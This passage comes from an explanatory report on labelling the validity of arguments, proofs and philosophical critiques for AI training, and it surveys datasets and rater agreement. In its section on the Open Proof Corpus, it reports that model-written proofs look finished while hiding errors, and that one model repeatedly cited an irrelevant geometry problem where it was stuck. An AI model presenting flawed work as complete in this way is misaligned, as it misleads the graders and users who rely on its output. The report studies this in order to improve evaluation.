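Pastor and Oostdijk limit the choice by requiring the missing link to fit a recognised pattern of everyday argument, such as relying on someone in a position to know. They drew 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 and immigration at random from an existing dataset, and raters decided whether each contained an argument with a missing premise, a missing conclusion, or neither. The missing part also had to take a side on one of the two topics. In an example from their guidelines, someone refuses a COVID vaccine because she wants to have babies one day. The hidden premise,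 that vaccines cause infertility, is false, and it is the only part of the argument a fact-checker would need to check.

Five raters and two validators worked on the tweets, and at least three raters labelled each one from scratch. While the team was still writing the guidelines, agreement on whether anything was missing started at an alpha of 0.02, which is close to chance. It rose to 0.45 by the third practice set, after the team made raters write out the premises and conclusion and defined the topics more precisely. Final agreement was 0.52 for most of the dataset, or 0.45 when raters also had to say which part was missing. Agreement on all three labels ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 between batches, mainly because different people labelled them. The work was slow, at about 7.5 tweets an hour, and most raters found more than two hours a day excruciating.

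Raters who chose the same label could also read an argument differently. For one angry tweet about vaccine data, two raters agreed that something was missing but reconstructed quite different arguments, and a third thought nothing was missing. Pastor and Oostdijk kept all the versions, and their first experiments suggest that a model can learn from the disagreement.

Training helps raters, but its effect can wear off, so testing them only before the task is evidently not enough. Saadat-Yazdi and Kökciyan taught three non-experts to rewrite arguments in a standard form and name the link between premise and conclusion. In "The car must have been speeding since it left tire marks", for instance, the link is that leaving tire marks is a sign of speeding. After a two-hour seminar, all three reached the required kappa of 0.75 with an expert on ten practice items within two rounds. Their labels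 diverged again during the main task, and the researchers discarded one person's work entirely.

### Fallacy labels

Other datasets record what is wrong with an argument. Much of this work comes from Jin and colleagues' *Logical Fallacy Detection* (2022), which contains 2,449 examples, mostly from quiz websites, and 1,079 from news articles about climate change. Its 13 classes, listed in *Multitask Instruction-based Prompting for Fallacy Recognition* (2023), include false causality, circular claims and attacks on the person. Some classes cover more than one kind of error. According to *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026), "intentional fallacy" includes both moving the goalposts and shifting the burden of proof, which have quite different structures.

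A dataset for training validity should not use fallacy labels as a substitute for validity labels, because some fallacies are valid and some sensible arguments are not. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) defines a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion, yet its list of fallacies includes circular reasoning. An argument that assumes its own conclusion can't have true premises and a false conclusion, so it is valid, even if it is useless. False dilemmas are often valid too. For example, "You support me or you are against America, and you don't support me, so you are against America" is valid but has a false premise. The definition also counts the sensible argument that Minnie the mouse probably has a tail as a fallacy.

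| Dataset | Items | Categories | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 3,528 short texts | 13 fallacies | Raters reconciled their differences | Merged into one answer |
| Helwe and colleagues | 200 texts | Over 20 fallacies | The researchers, together | Outsiders' F1 was 0.75 for any fallacy, 0.19 for the exact type |
| Ramponi and colleagues | 1,440 Italian posts | 20 fallacies | Two experts | Gamma 0.62 for the passage, 0.54 with the type |
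| Pastor and Oostdijk | 1,482 tweets | Missing premise, missing conclusion, neither | Three to five per tweet, then validators | Alpha 0.52 for two labels, 0.45 for three |

Helwe and colleagues discarded the labels of four older datasets and relabelled 200 of the texts, which took 130 person-hours. They allow several correct labels for one passage. For example, both "false causality" and "causal oversimplification" are correct for the argument that a candidate will win the next primary because he won the last one. Four outsiders then labelled 20 of the texts. Their F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed fallacies and false alarms, was respectable for detecting whether a passage was fallacious but very low for identifying the exact type. The outsiders still agreed better with the official labels than with one another.

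The Italian dataset, Faina, comes from *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025). Two experts marked passages over five rounds, discussed their differences after each round, and changed a label only where one of them had made a mistake. Gamma, which measures agreement when raters choose which passages to mark, was 0.71 for slogans but only 0.34 for cherry-picking. This may be because a rater can see a slogan on the page, but to spot cherry-picking has to know what evidence the writer left out. Just over half of the 11,064 marked passages are loaded language, name-calling or appeals to emotion, and many of these contain no inference that could be valid or invalid.

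Breaking fallacies into their parts hasn't improved agreement much. In *Flee the Flaw* (2024), raters fit 400 of Jin and colleagues' examples to templates showing how each argument works, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.54.

A more basic problem is that a collection of fallacies contains no good arguments. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (2024) used SNLI pairs as its valid examples and Jin and colleagues' texts as its fallacies. SNLI consists of photo captions, so a classifier could do well on this mixture by distinguishing captions from quiz questions. A better dataset would pair valid and invalid arguments about the same subject, in nearly the same words.

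### Believable conclusions

Raters who understand the strict question may still answer a different one. Evans, Barston and Pollard showed this in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (1983). They asked people to judge whether conclusions followed, and varied validity and believability independently. One of their valid arguments had an unbelievable conclusion:

1. No nutritional things are inexpensive.
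2. Some vitamin tablets are inexpensive.
3. So some vitamin tablets are not nutritional.

An invalid one had a believable conclusion:

1. No addictive things are inexpensive.
2. Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
3. So some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The premises of the cigarette argument imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, but they leave open whether everything addictive is a cigarette. Across three experiments, people accepted the conclusions at these rates:

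| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

Validity raised acceptance by 32 percentage points on average, and believability raised it by 47. People accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid ones with unbelievable conclusions, which suggests that raters could mislabel the duck and whale arguments.

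A majority vote would make some of these labels worse. If five independent raters each have a 71% chance of accepting an invalid argument, the majority will accept it about 85% of the time.

Language models have shown the same weakness. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews several studies of it. Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found human-like effects in syllogisms and in another classic reasoning task. Bertolazzi and colleagues (2024) found that models offered a choice of conclusions favoured plausible ones, whether or not they followed from the premises. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did better when the logically correct answer was also the intuitive one. The effect may be smaller in the much stronger models released since. Where it remains,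 a judge model can't be relied on to catch the raters' mistakes, because it is likely to make the same ones.

Developers can design items to reduce the effect of raters' beliefs about the conclusion. They can use nonsense terms, as in "No blips are wugs, some daxes are wugs, so some daxes are not blips", so that raters have no opinion about the conclusion. But a model trained only on such items may fail on real subjects, where beliefs interfere. Developers can also match the items, so that each logical form appears with both believable and unbelievable conclusions, and valid and invalid arguments are equally believable overall. Believability then doesn't predict the correct label, and developers can measure how much it sways each rater. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) filled eight argument templates with 20 sets of words for each of three kinds of content, which gave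 240 valid and 240 invalid problems.

Raters can also do the matching themselves by keeping an argument's form and changing its subject. The duck argument then becomes "Some swimmers are fish, no fish are mammals, so no swimmers are mammals". Both premises are true, but the conclusion is false because some swimmers are human, and humans are mammals. The form is therefore invalid, and so is the duck argument.

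### Disputed rules of inference

A few disagreements about validity would survive perfect instructions and perfect raters, because philosophers disagree about the rules themselves. Even modus ponens, the rule that takes one from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B", has a well-known challenger. In *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens* (1985), Vann McGee considered the US presidential election of 1980. Shortly before the vote, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with John Anderson, another Republican, a distant third. McGee's argument runs:

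1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.
3. So if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

Someone who had seen the polls had good reason to believe both premises. But the conclusion looks wrong, because if Reagan had lost, the winner would almost certainly have been Carter.

Sinnott-Armstrong, Moor and Fogelin replied in *A Defense of Modus Ponens* (1986). One way to defend the rule is to give "if" its meaning in standard logic, where "if not A, then B" amounts to "A or B". The conclusion then means only that Reagan or Anderson will win, which is the same as the second premise. Suppose the chances were 70% for Reagan, 28% for Carter and 2% for Anderson. On this reading, the second premise and the conclusion are both 72% likely. On the everyday reading, the conclusion concerns only the 30% of cases in which Reagan loses, and Anderson wins about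 7% of those (2 out of 30). On this defense, the argument seems to fail because people hear the conclusion in the everyday sense.

McGee's supporters can reply that people argue using the everyday sense, so a theory of good reasoning in English should apply to it. Neither side has made a mistake that more careful labelling would correct.

A solver that uses standard logic will label the argument valid. A rater who rejects it may have understood it better than one who recognises the pattern and ticks "valid", so items like this test raters' competence poorly. The difficulty comes from having one "if" inside another, which is rare in short arguments. Developers can leave such items out, or keep them and record which reading of "if" the label assumes.

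## Grading proofs and chains of reasoning

A mathematical proof is a chain of inferences, and a single invalid one leaves the conclusion unproved, even if the conclusion is true. A rater therefore has to judge the validity of many inferences, and can record those judgements as one verdict for the whole proof, a score against a marking scheme, or a label for each step.

### One solution, labelled three ways

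Suppose a problem asks for a proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n, and a model writes:

1. n³ − n equals (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), which is a product of three consecutive whole numbers.
2. One of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so the product is divisible by 2.
3. For n = 2, 3 and 4, the product is 6, 24 and 60. These are all divisible by 3, so the product is always divisible by 3.
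4. A number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6, so n³ − n is always divisible by 6.

Step 3 is faulty because it infers a general rule from three cases. The rule is true, since one of any three consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 3, but the solution omits this reason. A marking scheme might offer 1 point for step 1, 2 for step 2, 3 for step 3 and 1 for the conclusion.

| Kind of label | Label for this solution |
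|---|---|
| One verdict | Incorrect |
| Score | 1 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 4 out of 7 |
| Step labels | Correct, correct, incorrect, and step 4 depends on the rule |

Suppose step 3 of a solution is wrong and step 4 reasons correctly from it. A rater who judges step 4 by itself will call it correct. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) counts every step after the first major mistake as incorrect. Other projects stop labeling after the first error.

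A single verdict is the quickest label to give, and it records whether the theorem has been proved, but it doesn't show the model being trained where a proof went wrong. A score distinguishes a nearly complete proof from a hopeless one, but every problem needs its own marking scheme. Step labels locate the error, but they cost the most and are hard to apply to omissions. If a proof leaves out a case, the instructions have to specify which step to mark as wrong, for instance the first one that relies on the missing case.

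Developers can't skip all three, because a right final answer doesn't guarantee a right proof. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) tested this on contest problems with short answers. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally good at finding answers, but when a valid proof was also required, o3's score fell by almost 30% and Gemini's by only 8%.

### How the Open Proof Corpus was made

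The corpus contains 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems. Six language models wrote the proofs. Over four weeks, 13 judges graded them as correct or incorrect and wrote a short reason for each grade. Every judge had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. One experienced judge coordinated the others and answered their questions.

Dekoninck and colleagues chose problems to get a useful mix of correct and incorrect proofs. They looked for contests where models succeeded about half the time, and added more international contests when models reached about 65% on national ones. In the end, 43% of the proofs were correct.

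In a pilot, four experienced judges graded about 300 proofs, and roughly 35% of the proofs went to two judges each. The team encouraged the judges to ask about even small ambiguities, then used their feedback to refine the instructions and the grading website.

Under the resulting rules, a proof counts as correct if it would earn at least 5 of the 7 points available at an olympiad. It loses one point for each small calculation error, skipped easy step, or missed edge case that is easy to settle. A proof fails if the solver calls a step trivial when it isn't obvious, leaves out heavy algebra, generalises from a pattern without proving it, or cites a theorem that a judge can't quickly find online. The proof in the example above fails under the rule about patterns. Without that rule, a lenient judge could have decided that step 3 was easy to repair and passed the proof.

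"Correct" is therefore a looser label than "valid". A proof with two small gaps can pass, even though its conclusion doesn't strictly follow from what is written. This is sensible for proofs that people will read, since they can fill small gaps themselves. But a developer shouldn't mix these labels with those from a proof-checking program, which rejects any gap.

For each proof, the judge saw the problem, a reference solution if there was one, and the proof without the model's name. Later in the project, most judges also saw an AI-written summary of possible faults. Judges could highlight faulty sentences and report badly stated problems. They could also mark a verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of the proofs, or abstain if a proof was too convoluted or outside their expertise. Abstention keeps guesses out of the dataset, but it may also remove some of the proofs that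 are hardest to judge.

Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs and gave the same verdict on 90.4% of those. The coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because a judge had overlooked an error, so clearer instructions would not have prevented most of them. In NewsBench, by contrast, raters mostly accepted the same facts about the news claims but differed in how strictly they applied the standard. A second judge would have caught many of the overlooked errors in the proofs, but about 90% of the proofs had only one judge.

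The errors are easy to miss because only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote all but five of those. The rest look like finished proofs, but some reverse an inequality halfway through a long calculation or confuse two angles in a diagram. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same 2004 geometry problem in over 15 solutions, often to problems unrelated to geometry. It always did so where it seemed unable to continue the proof, so a judge who didn't check the citation would have missed the gap.

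### Scores and partial credit

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofBench, a set of 435 model-written proofs of 145 contest problems. Five experts scored the proofs from 0 to 7 so that the labels would distinguish a nearly complete proof from a worthless one.

Each problem has its own marking scheme. The scheme for one problem about polynomials gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 points for each of three later steps. It also sets maximum scores, so a proof with a flawed key lemma can get at most 5 points, however good the rest is. Working through specific examples earns no points.

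Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the schemes from reference solutions, and the experts judged about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality. Graders used each scheme as a guide rather than a checklist. This helps them avoid marking down valid proofs that take an unexpected route, and it probably also reduces grading errors caused by the weaker schemes.

Some of the proofs (41%) were scored by more than one expert. These experts' scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time, and they settled the remaining differences by discussion. The 87.5% figure measures something different from the Open Proof Corpus's 90.4%. Two experts who give a proof 4 and 5 points agree within one point, but under the corpus's rule, a 4 means "incorrect" and a 5 means "correct".

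Experts agree on the exact score much less often. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, had two experts score 48 solutions to the 2025 US olympiad. The experts gave the same score to 58% of them and came within one point on 85%. The team had made the solutions by planting errors in correct proofs, each meant to lose a certain number of points. Each solution therefore had an intended score before anyone graded it, which is about as close as partial credit comes to ground truth. But planted errors may differ from the ones models make by themselves.

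The experts reached 0.76 on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. Language models stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and none got above 0.53 without them. Grading without them is harder because a model must work out how to solve the problem before it can judge an attempt. The test covers only six problems, and models such as Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash were no longer the strongest available when the study appeared in October 2026. Still, the result is a reason not to let a model award partial credit unchecked.

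Models seem to be better at judging whether a proof is correct than at scoring it. GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of a test set from the Open Proof Corpus, about as often as two judges agreed with each other. A marking scheme makes models' scores considerably more accurate. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 only the problem and the proof, its scores were off by 1.68 points on average and tended to be almost a point too high. When they added a reference solution and a marking scheme, the average error fell to 0.96 and the scores no longer tended to be too high.

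Ospanov and colleagues also had a model write a defence of every possible score from 0 to 7, then rate the defences, spending more effort on the promising ones. This raised the kappa of one mid-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 0.41 at best to 0.57, but the best model in the comparison stayed at 0.66.

Another way to handle one-point differences is to ignore most of them. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) released 1,000 human-graded proofs and sorted the scores into four classes to reduce noise. Their guideline gives 7 points to a correct proof, 6 to one with minor errors, 1 to a mostly incorrect one with some relevant results, and 0 to the rest. Graders could still choose any whole number, but the guideline describes no score between 1 and 6, presumably because olympiad proofs tend to either work apart from details or not work at all. The solution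 about n³ − n, which got 4 points, would be hard to place under this guideline.

### A label for every step

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* describes an efficient way to label the steps of a solution. Raters saw a school mathematics problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked only the first step with a major mistake. Every earlier step counted as correct and every later step as incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

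The instructions defined a major mistake as "a step where the information expressed is incorrect", or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. This definition works for arithmetic but not for proofs. In the example above, step 3 is true and the solver wouldn't have to undo it, so a rater could fairly accept it. Raters of proofs need to check whether each step follows from the earlier ones, as well as whether it is true.

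In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI scaled up the method with PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human labels on the steps of model-written solutions. Raters gave +1 to a good step, −1 to an incorrect one, and 0 to one that was not wrong but made no progress. One problem was to find the largest number that divides both 20! (the product of the numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. Raters gave 0 to a model's first step, which only restated the problem, and −1 to its claim that 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴, because 2⁵ × 10⁴ is 320,000.

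In the first phase, raters often labelled several alternatives for the next step, and they could write their own if all were wrong. In the second phase, they stopped labelling a solution at its first error, and the team used its latest reward model to choose which solutions to send them. The team also screened raters with 30 questions and mixed solutions with known labels into their work.

Lightman and colleagues used the labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. They had it choose among many attempts at each problem in a representative sample from MATH, a standard set of contest problems, and it chose a correct solution for 78% of them. A reward model trained only on final answers did significantly worse. This result made step labels popular, but they are expensive. *ScalePRM* (2025) points out that the 800,000 labels cover just 12,000 problems.

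The step labels in PRM800K also contain errors. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / openai/prm800k issues and pull requests* includes the query "Question about the correctness of step-level rating". *VersaPRM* (2025) cites a discussion from the same site for an estimate that PRM800K is around 80% accurate. A discussion thread is weak evidence, but the figure is plausible because it seems to refer to whole solutions, and small error rates add up over many steps. If a rater labels each step correctly 98% of the time and a solution has ten steps, only about 82% of solutions will have no wrong labels.

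Reward models trained on step labels for mathematics may also learn little about reasoning in other subjects. *VersaPRM* tested a reward model trained on PRM800K by using it to weight a model's votes among possible answers. Compared with a simple majority vote, the weighting raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points on mathematics questions but by only 0.3 on philosophy questions.

Because of the cost, developers now mostly have machines produce the labels. One widespread method starts from a step and has a model finish the solution n times. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) gives the formula:

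q = (1/n) · Σ 1[aᵢ = a\*]

Here aᵢ is the answer that the i-th attempt reaches, a\* is the right answer, and 1[…] equals 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. So the quality q of a step is the share of attempts from that point that end in the right answer.

Suppose the problem in the example had been to find the largest number that always divides n³ − n. The answer is 6, and nearly every attempt that continues from the faulty step 3 would reach it, so the step would score close to 1. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a model makes an error and later corrects it, so the faulty step still gets a high score. The score also depends on which model finishes the solution, even though the step's validity does not.

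*ScalePRM* does without a known answer by having a model check each step several times and pooling the results. Pooling removes random slips, but not mistakes the model makes every time. *VersaPRM*'s results also suggest caution about subjects without an answer key. Its labelling model was given the right answers, and in a small sample the researchers agreed with 83% of the solutions it passed. When the model was given neither the answers nor the definitions of the labels, agreement on those solutions fell to 7%. The model dates from 2024, and a current one would probably do much better.

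By 2026, people in such projects often audited labels instead of producing them. For *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), a paper on software testing, researchers checked 450 machine-made step labels and corrected 46, about 10%. They started from the machine's labels, so they may have accepted some they would not have given themselves.

*PRO-Step* (2026) concerns models that search for documents to answer questions. Its team labelled 50 sequences of steps by the same criteria as the labelling model and agreed with it 84% of the time. In a separate comparison with a stronger model, kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, which were judged on whether they added anything new and useful. The last figure is rough because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the comparison. Still, a developer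 who wants labels for reasoning should check agreement on those steps separately, because a good overall average can hide poor agreement on them.

### When a proof checker replaces the rater

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) warns that a process reward model is still a learned scorer with exploitable errors. The proof checker Lean does not have this weakness in judging steps. The proof's author writes both the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from its rules, so nobody needs to grade the steps. The solution about n³ − n would fail at step 3, because no rule leads from three cases to all whole numbers.

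Until recently, models could seldom write formal proofs. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues compared models on problems from the Putnam, a difficult undergraduate contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct ordinary proofs for almost 83% of the problems, while the best specialised model for formal proofs managed less than 19%. Seed-Prover, a more elaborate private system, had reached 50%. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* still described the correctness of research-level proofs as hard to establish without expert review.

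By August, a model could formalise research results too. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results with proofs in Lean, and the company took responsibility for their correctness. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an internal model found the arguments and people used it to prepare the manuscripts. The model then formalised each argument.

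Formalising a proof can expose errors that readers overlook. A wrong sign is easy to miss in a long calculation, but Lean would reject a proof that relied on one. If the wrong sign is in the theorem's statement, however, Lean will accept a valid proof of the altered theorem.

The most important judgement left to people is therefore whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone formalises the example as "there is a whole number n for which n³ − n is divisible by 6" instead of "for every whole number n". Lean will accept a one-line proof that uses n = 2. Some mistakes are harder to see because symbols can have unexpected meanings. In Lean, subtracting natural numbers never gives a result below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. One can then prove that the difference between two natural numbers is never negative, which is false in ordinary mathematics.

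This is the same weakness as in the FOLIO story about James, where the solver gave the right answer for the formulas but the wrong one for the English. It is worse in research mathematics, because a theorem may rest on dozens of definitions and an error in any of them can change what the theorem means. A rater may also need to check which unproved assumptions the proof uses. Lean can list them, but only a person who knows the subject can judge whether they are acceptable.

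The remaining task is much smaller than grading a proof. A rater can compare a few lines of formal code, plus any new definitions, with the original statement and label the formal version as equivalent, weaker, stronger or simply different. A weaker statement, such as one that covers only even n, can have a correct proof and still leave the problem unsolved. To catch misreadings, one rater can translate the formal statement back into English without seeing the original, and a second can compare that translation with the original. Checking a few known cases also helps. For example, the formal expression should give 6 when n = 2.

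People also have to judge the written manuscript, because its explanation may contain an error that the formal proof avoids, or describe a more general result than the one Lean checked. A developer training a model to write proofs for human readers therefore needs human labels for the prose, even when the theorem is certain.

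## Rating philosophical and other contested arguments

A proof checker can establish that a theorem follows from its axioms, but no comparable tool can establish the truth of utilitarianism, the view that the right action is whichever produces the most well-being overall. Competent philosophers have disagreed about it for two centuries, so a "true" or "false" label would mostly reflect which philosopher assigned it. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes having raters judge how much a critique damages a position. A position is a text that states or argues for a view, and a critique is a text that tries to refute the position.

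The method is for "conceptual questions". Nobody can realistically look up or test the answers to these questions, and there is no accepted method for finding them, but people can make progress by considering arguments. Free will and consciousness are typical subjects. Many subjects raise both conceptual questions and other kinds. Voting systems, for example, raise the mathematical question of whether a list of requirements contradicts itself and the conceptual question of what makes a system fair.

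### Why arguments may be easier to rate than conclusions

Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob makes two objections. The first is that our moral intuitions depend on more than consequences, since most people would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one but would not push a man in front of it to save the five. The second is that utilitarianism gives no clear guidance if the total amount of well-being is infinite.

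A rater who accepts utilitarianism and one who rejects it can agree on much about these two objections. Both are sensible. The trolley objection is more central, because it attacks the idea that only consequences matter, but the infinity objection is harder to argue with, because it doesn't rely on intuitions. If Alice had said that she was only discussing finite cases, the infinity objection would be almost irrelevant. If she had already discussed the trolley problem, a brief version of the trolley objection would be weak.

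Cooper and colleagues use examples like this to argue that raters can evaluate arguments more easily than conclusions, and more easily still when they can see what the position has already addressed. They add that it sometimes helps to rate one quality at a time, such as how central an objection is. Finally, they claim that evaluating arguments helps people reach conclusions. If it doesn't, the labels could be accurate but of little use.

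Their evidence is mostly informal. Few major philosophical debates have ended, yet both sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and textbooks focus on them. But people can agree that an argument deserves attention without agreeing that it succeeds. For example, a compatibilist may teach the argument that earlier causes rule out free will and still think it fails.

The team's own ratings are better evidence. In a test, several people rated the same critiques and then discussed them. They largely agreed about how strong one critique was, even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was correct. This shows that raters can separate the two judgements, though a single critique isn't enough to establish a general rule.

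The final claim is based on the fact that people use arguments to reach conclusions. But a person who has correctly rated ten critiques of utilitarianism still has to weigh the good ones against each other and against the problems of rival theories. A model could learn to rate single critiques well and still be bad at this weighing.

### How views about the conclusion can return

One objection is that raters can't keep their views about the conclusion out of their ratings. If a position rests entirely on the existence of God and the critique is simply that God doesn't exist, the rater has to take a side. Arguments that rely on an imagined case raise a similar problem, because a rater's intuition about the case often matches their view of the conclusion.

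One position in the dataset holds that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only other people's interference can do that. A critic compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth. Both live with the same constraint, so the critic finds it odd to say that only one of them is unfree to walk. Four raters gave this critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78 out of 1, and they still disagreed widely after discussing it. Someone who already thinks poverty restricts freedom will probably find the comparison more compelling.

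PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes an experiment in which people's beliefs affected their ratings of arguments about three times as much as the quality of the arguments did. The result was the same in a second experiment, where half the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs.

Cooper and colleagues accept that their ratings are partly subjective, but found that raters disagreed much more often about what a text meant than about bottom-line views. They acknowledge that other raters might have produced a different result. This matters because most of the raters were co-authors of the paper and probably share many philosophical assumptions. A panel that included a Catholic theologian and a Marxist would be a harder test of the method.

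### What LMCA contains

The Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset contained 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings in August 2026, according to Cooper and colleagues. Its subjects include decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and the risks of advanced AI. A position can be anything from a single statement to a blog post.

The September 2025 draft of the paper describes an earlier version with 951 rated critiques of 442 positions. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. The positions came from these sources:

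| Source | Positions |
|---|---|
| Books | 168 |
| Magazines, blogs and online forums | 108 |
| Mostly written by language models | 68 |
| Volunteers' philosophy coursework | 41 |
| Other datasets, such as transcribed debates | 28 |
| Written by hand for the dataset | 27 |

The team chose many of the model-written critiques for their difficulty. They had language models write a large number of critiques, had their best judge models rate them all, and picked those on which the judges disagreed most. They also added some critiques that the judges had rated highly, rightly or wrongly. A person made the final selection for variety and interest. This focuses expert time where it helps models most, but it also makes a model's error rate on LMCA a poor guide to its error rate on ordinary critiques.

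Rating a short position and critique takes about 5 to 15 minutes. At ten minutes each, 2,140 ratings would take about 360 hours, and longer texts and second looks add to that. Raters don't see where a text came from, although they could for a few early ratings. When two raters give very different scores, they discuss the item, and a rater who overlooked something can add a new rating. The dataset keeps both ratings.

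### The seven ratings

Raters score every critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

| Rating | What the rater judges | Meaning of a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | Without them, it collapses |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | It refutes them completely |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true | It contains no false claims |
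| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can work out what it means | Its meaning is precise |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing | It is all padding |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point | It makes only one point |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | It refutes the position and is well written |

A high score is bad for dead weight and neither good nor bad for single issue, which just describes the critique.

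A critique's correctness and strength often differ. It can have perfect correctness but almost no strength if its objections are true but trivial. It can also have full strength despite poor correctness, if it makes one decisive argument alongside several false remarks. When raters can't tell whether a claim is true, they enter the probability that it is. They have to check mathematical claims where practical, but can guess at facts that are hard to look up.

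A critique's strength rating depends on the reasons it gives, so a confident tone or an appeal to authority adds nothing to the rating. For example, if a position defends dualism, the view that mind and matter are distinct, the reply that most philosophers reject it gets a strength of 0. Pointing out that a plausible claim lacks support raises the rating only a little. To get a high score, a critic usually has to give reasons to think the claim is false.

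Clarity measures whether a reader can eventually work out exactly what an argument means, so a dense but rigorous proof can score 1. The scale is partly meant to catch arguments too obscure for anyone to find the mistake. Dead weight covers empty phrases, such as a complaint that the position ignores "nuanced complexities" without saying which ones. A bad argument doesn't count as dead weight, because it attempts to refute something.

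To get the overall score, raters start by multiplying strength by centrality, then adjust for the other criteria. Insight and good writing might raise an average critique from 0.5 to 0.6. A perfect refutation surrounded by errors and rambling text might get only 0.5.

Under the rubric, raters should also read a position fairly literally. If the position is only that one voting system is harder to manipulate than another, the objection that the system elects extremists has a centrality of 0, because the position doesn't include the claim that the system is better overall. If a position has two equally plausible readings and the critique refutes only one, the critique scores very low. Raters should also ignore points that anyone holding the position would already have taken into account, such as the fact that policies can have drawbacks.

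None of the seven scales measures validity. The strength scale covers both critiques that expose a bad inference and critiques that refute a premise. The scales also don't measure persuasiveness in the usual sense, because the rubric's standard is how much a reader's confidence in the position should fall, which may be very different from how much it would fall.

### Why strength and centrality belong together

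Strength and centrality make most sense as a product, which measures how much of the position the critique refutes:

strength × centrality = (confidence before − confidence after) ÷ confidence before

"Confidence" here means the confidence of a reader who found the position convincing before seeing the critique. The rubric illustrates this with a conclusion supported by two independent reasons. Suppose someone argues that ice has a 50% chance of closing a bridge this winter, and that repairs have an independent 50% chance of closing it. The chance that at least one of them closes it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%.

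Now a critic proves that there will be no ice. The repairs are still as likely as before, so the chance of closure falls from 75% to 50%. This drop of 25 percentage points is a third of the original 75, so the claim about ice has a centrality of 1/3. The critic has refuted the claim completely, so strength is 1 and the product of centrality and strength is also 1/3.

The critic might then add a hopeless argument that the repairs won't happen. The critique now attacks both grounds, so its centrality rises to 1, but it does no more damage than before. Its strength therefore falls to 1/3 under the rubric, and the failed argument affects only other scores, such as correctness.

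| Critique | Centrality | Strength | Product | Chance of closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refutes the ice | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 50% |
| Halves the chance of ice | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 62.5% |
| Refutes the ice, fails on the repairs | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50% |
| Refutes both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Few real positions come with probabilities, so raters usually have to estimate the fall in confidence. They also have to decide which claim a critique is attacking, and the separate scores for centrality and strength can change a lot depending on what they choose. Suppose a critic says that a voting system is bad because it fails some "extremely important" test, which in fact hardly matters. Centrality is high and strength is low if the target is the claim that the system passes every important test, but the reverse is true if the target is the claim that it passes this particular test. The product of the two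 scores is small either way, because the critique does little damage.

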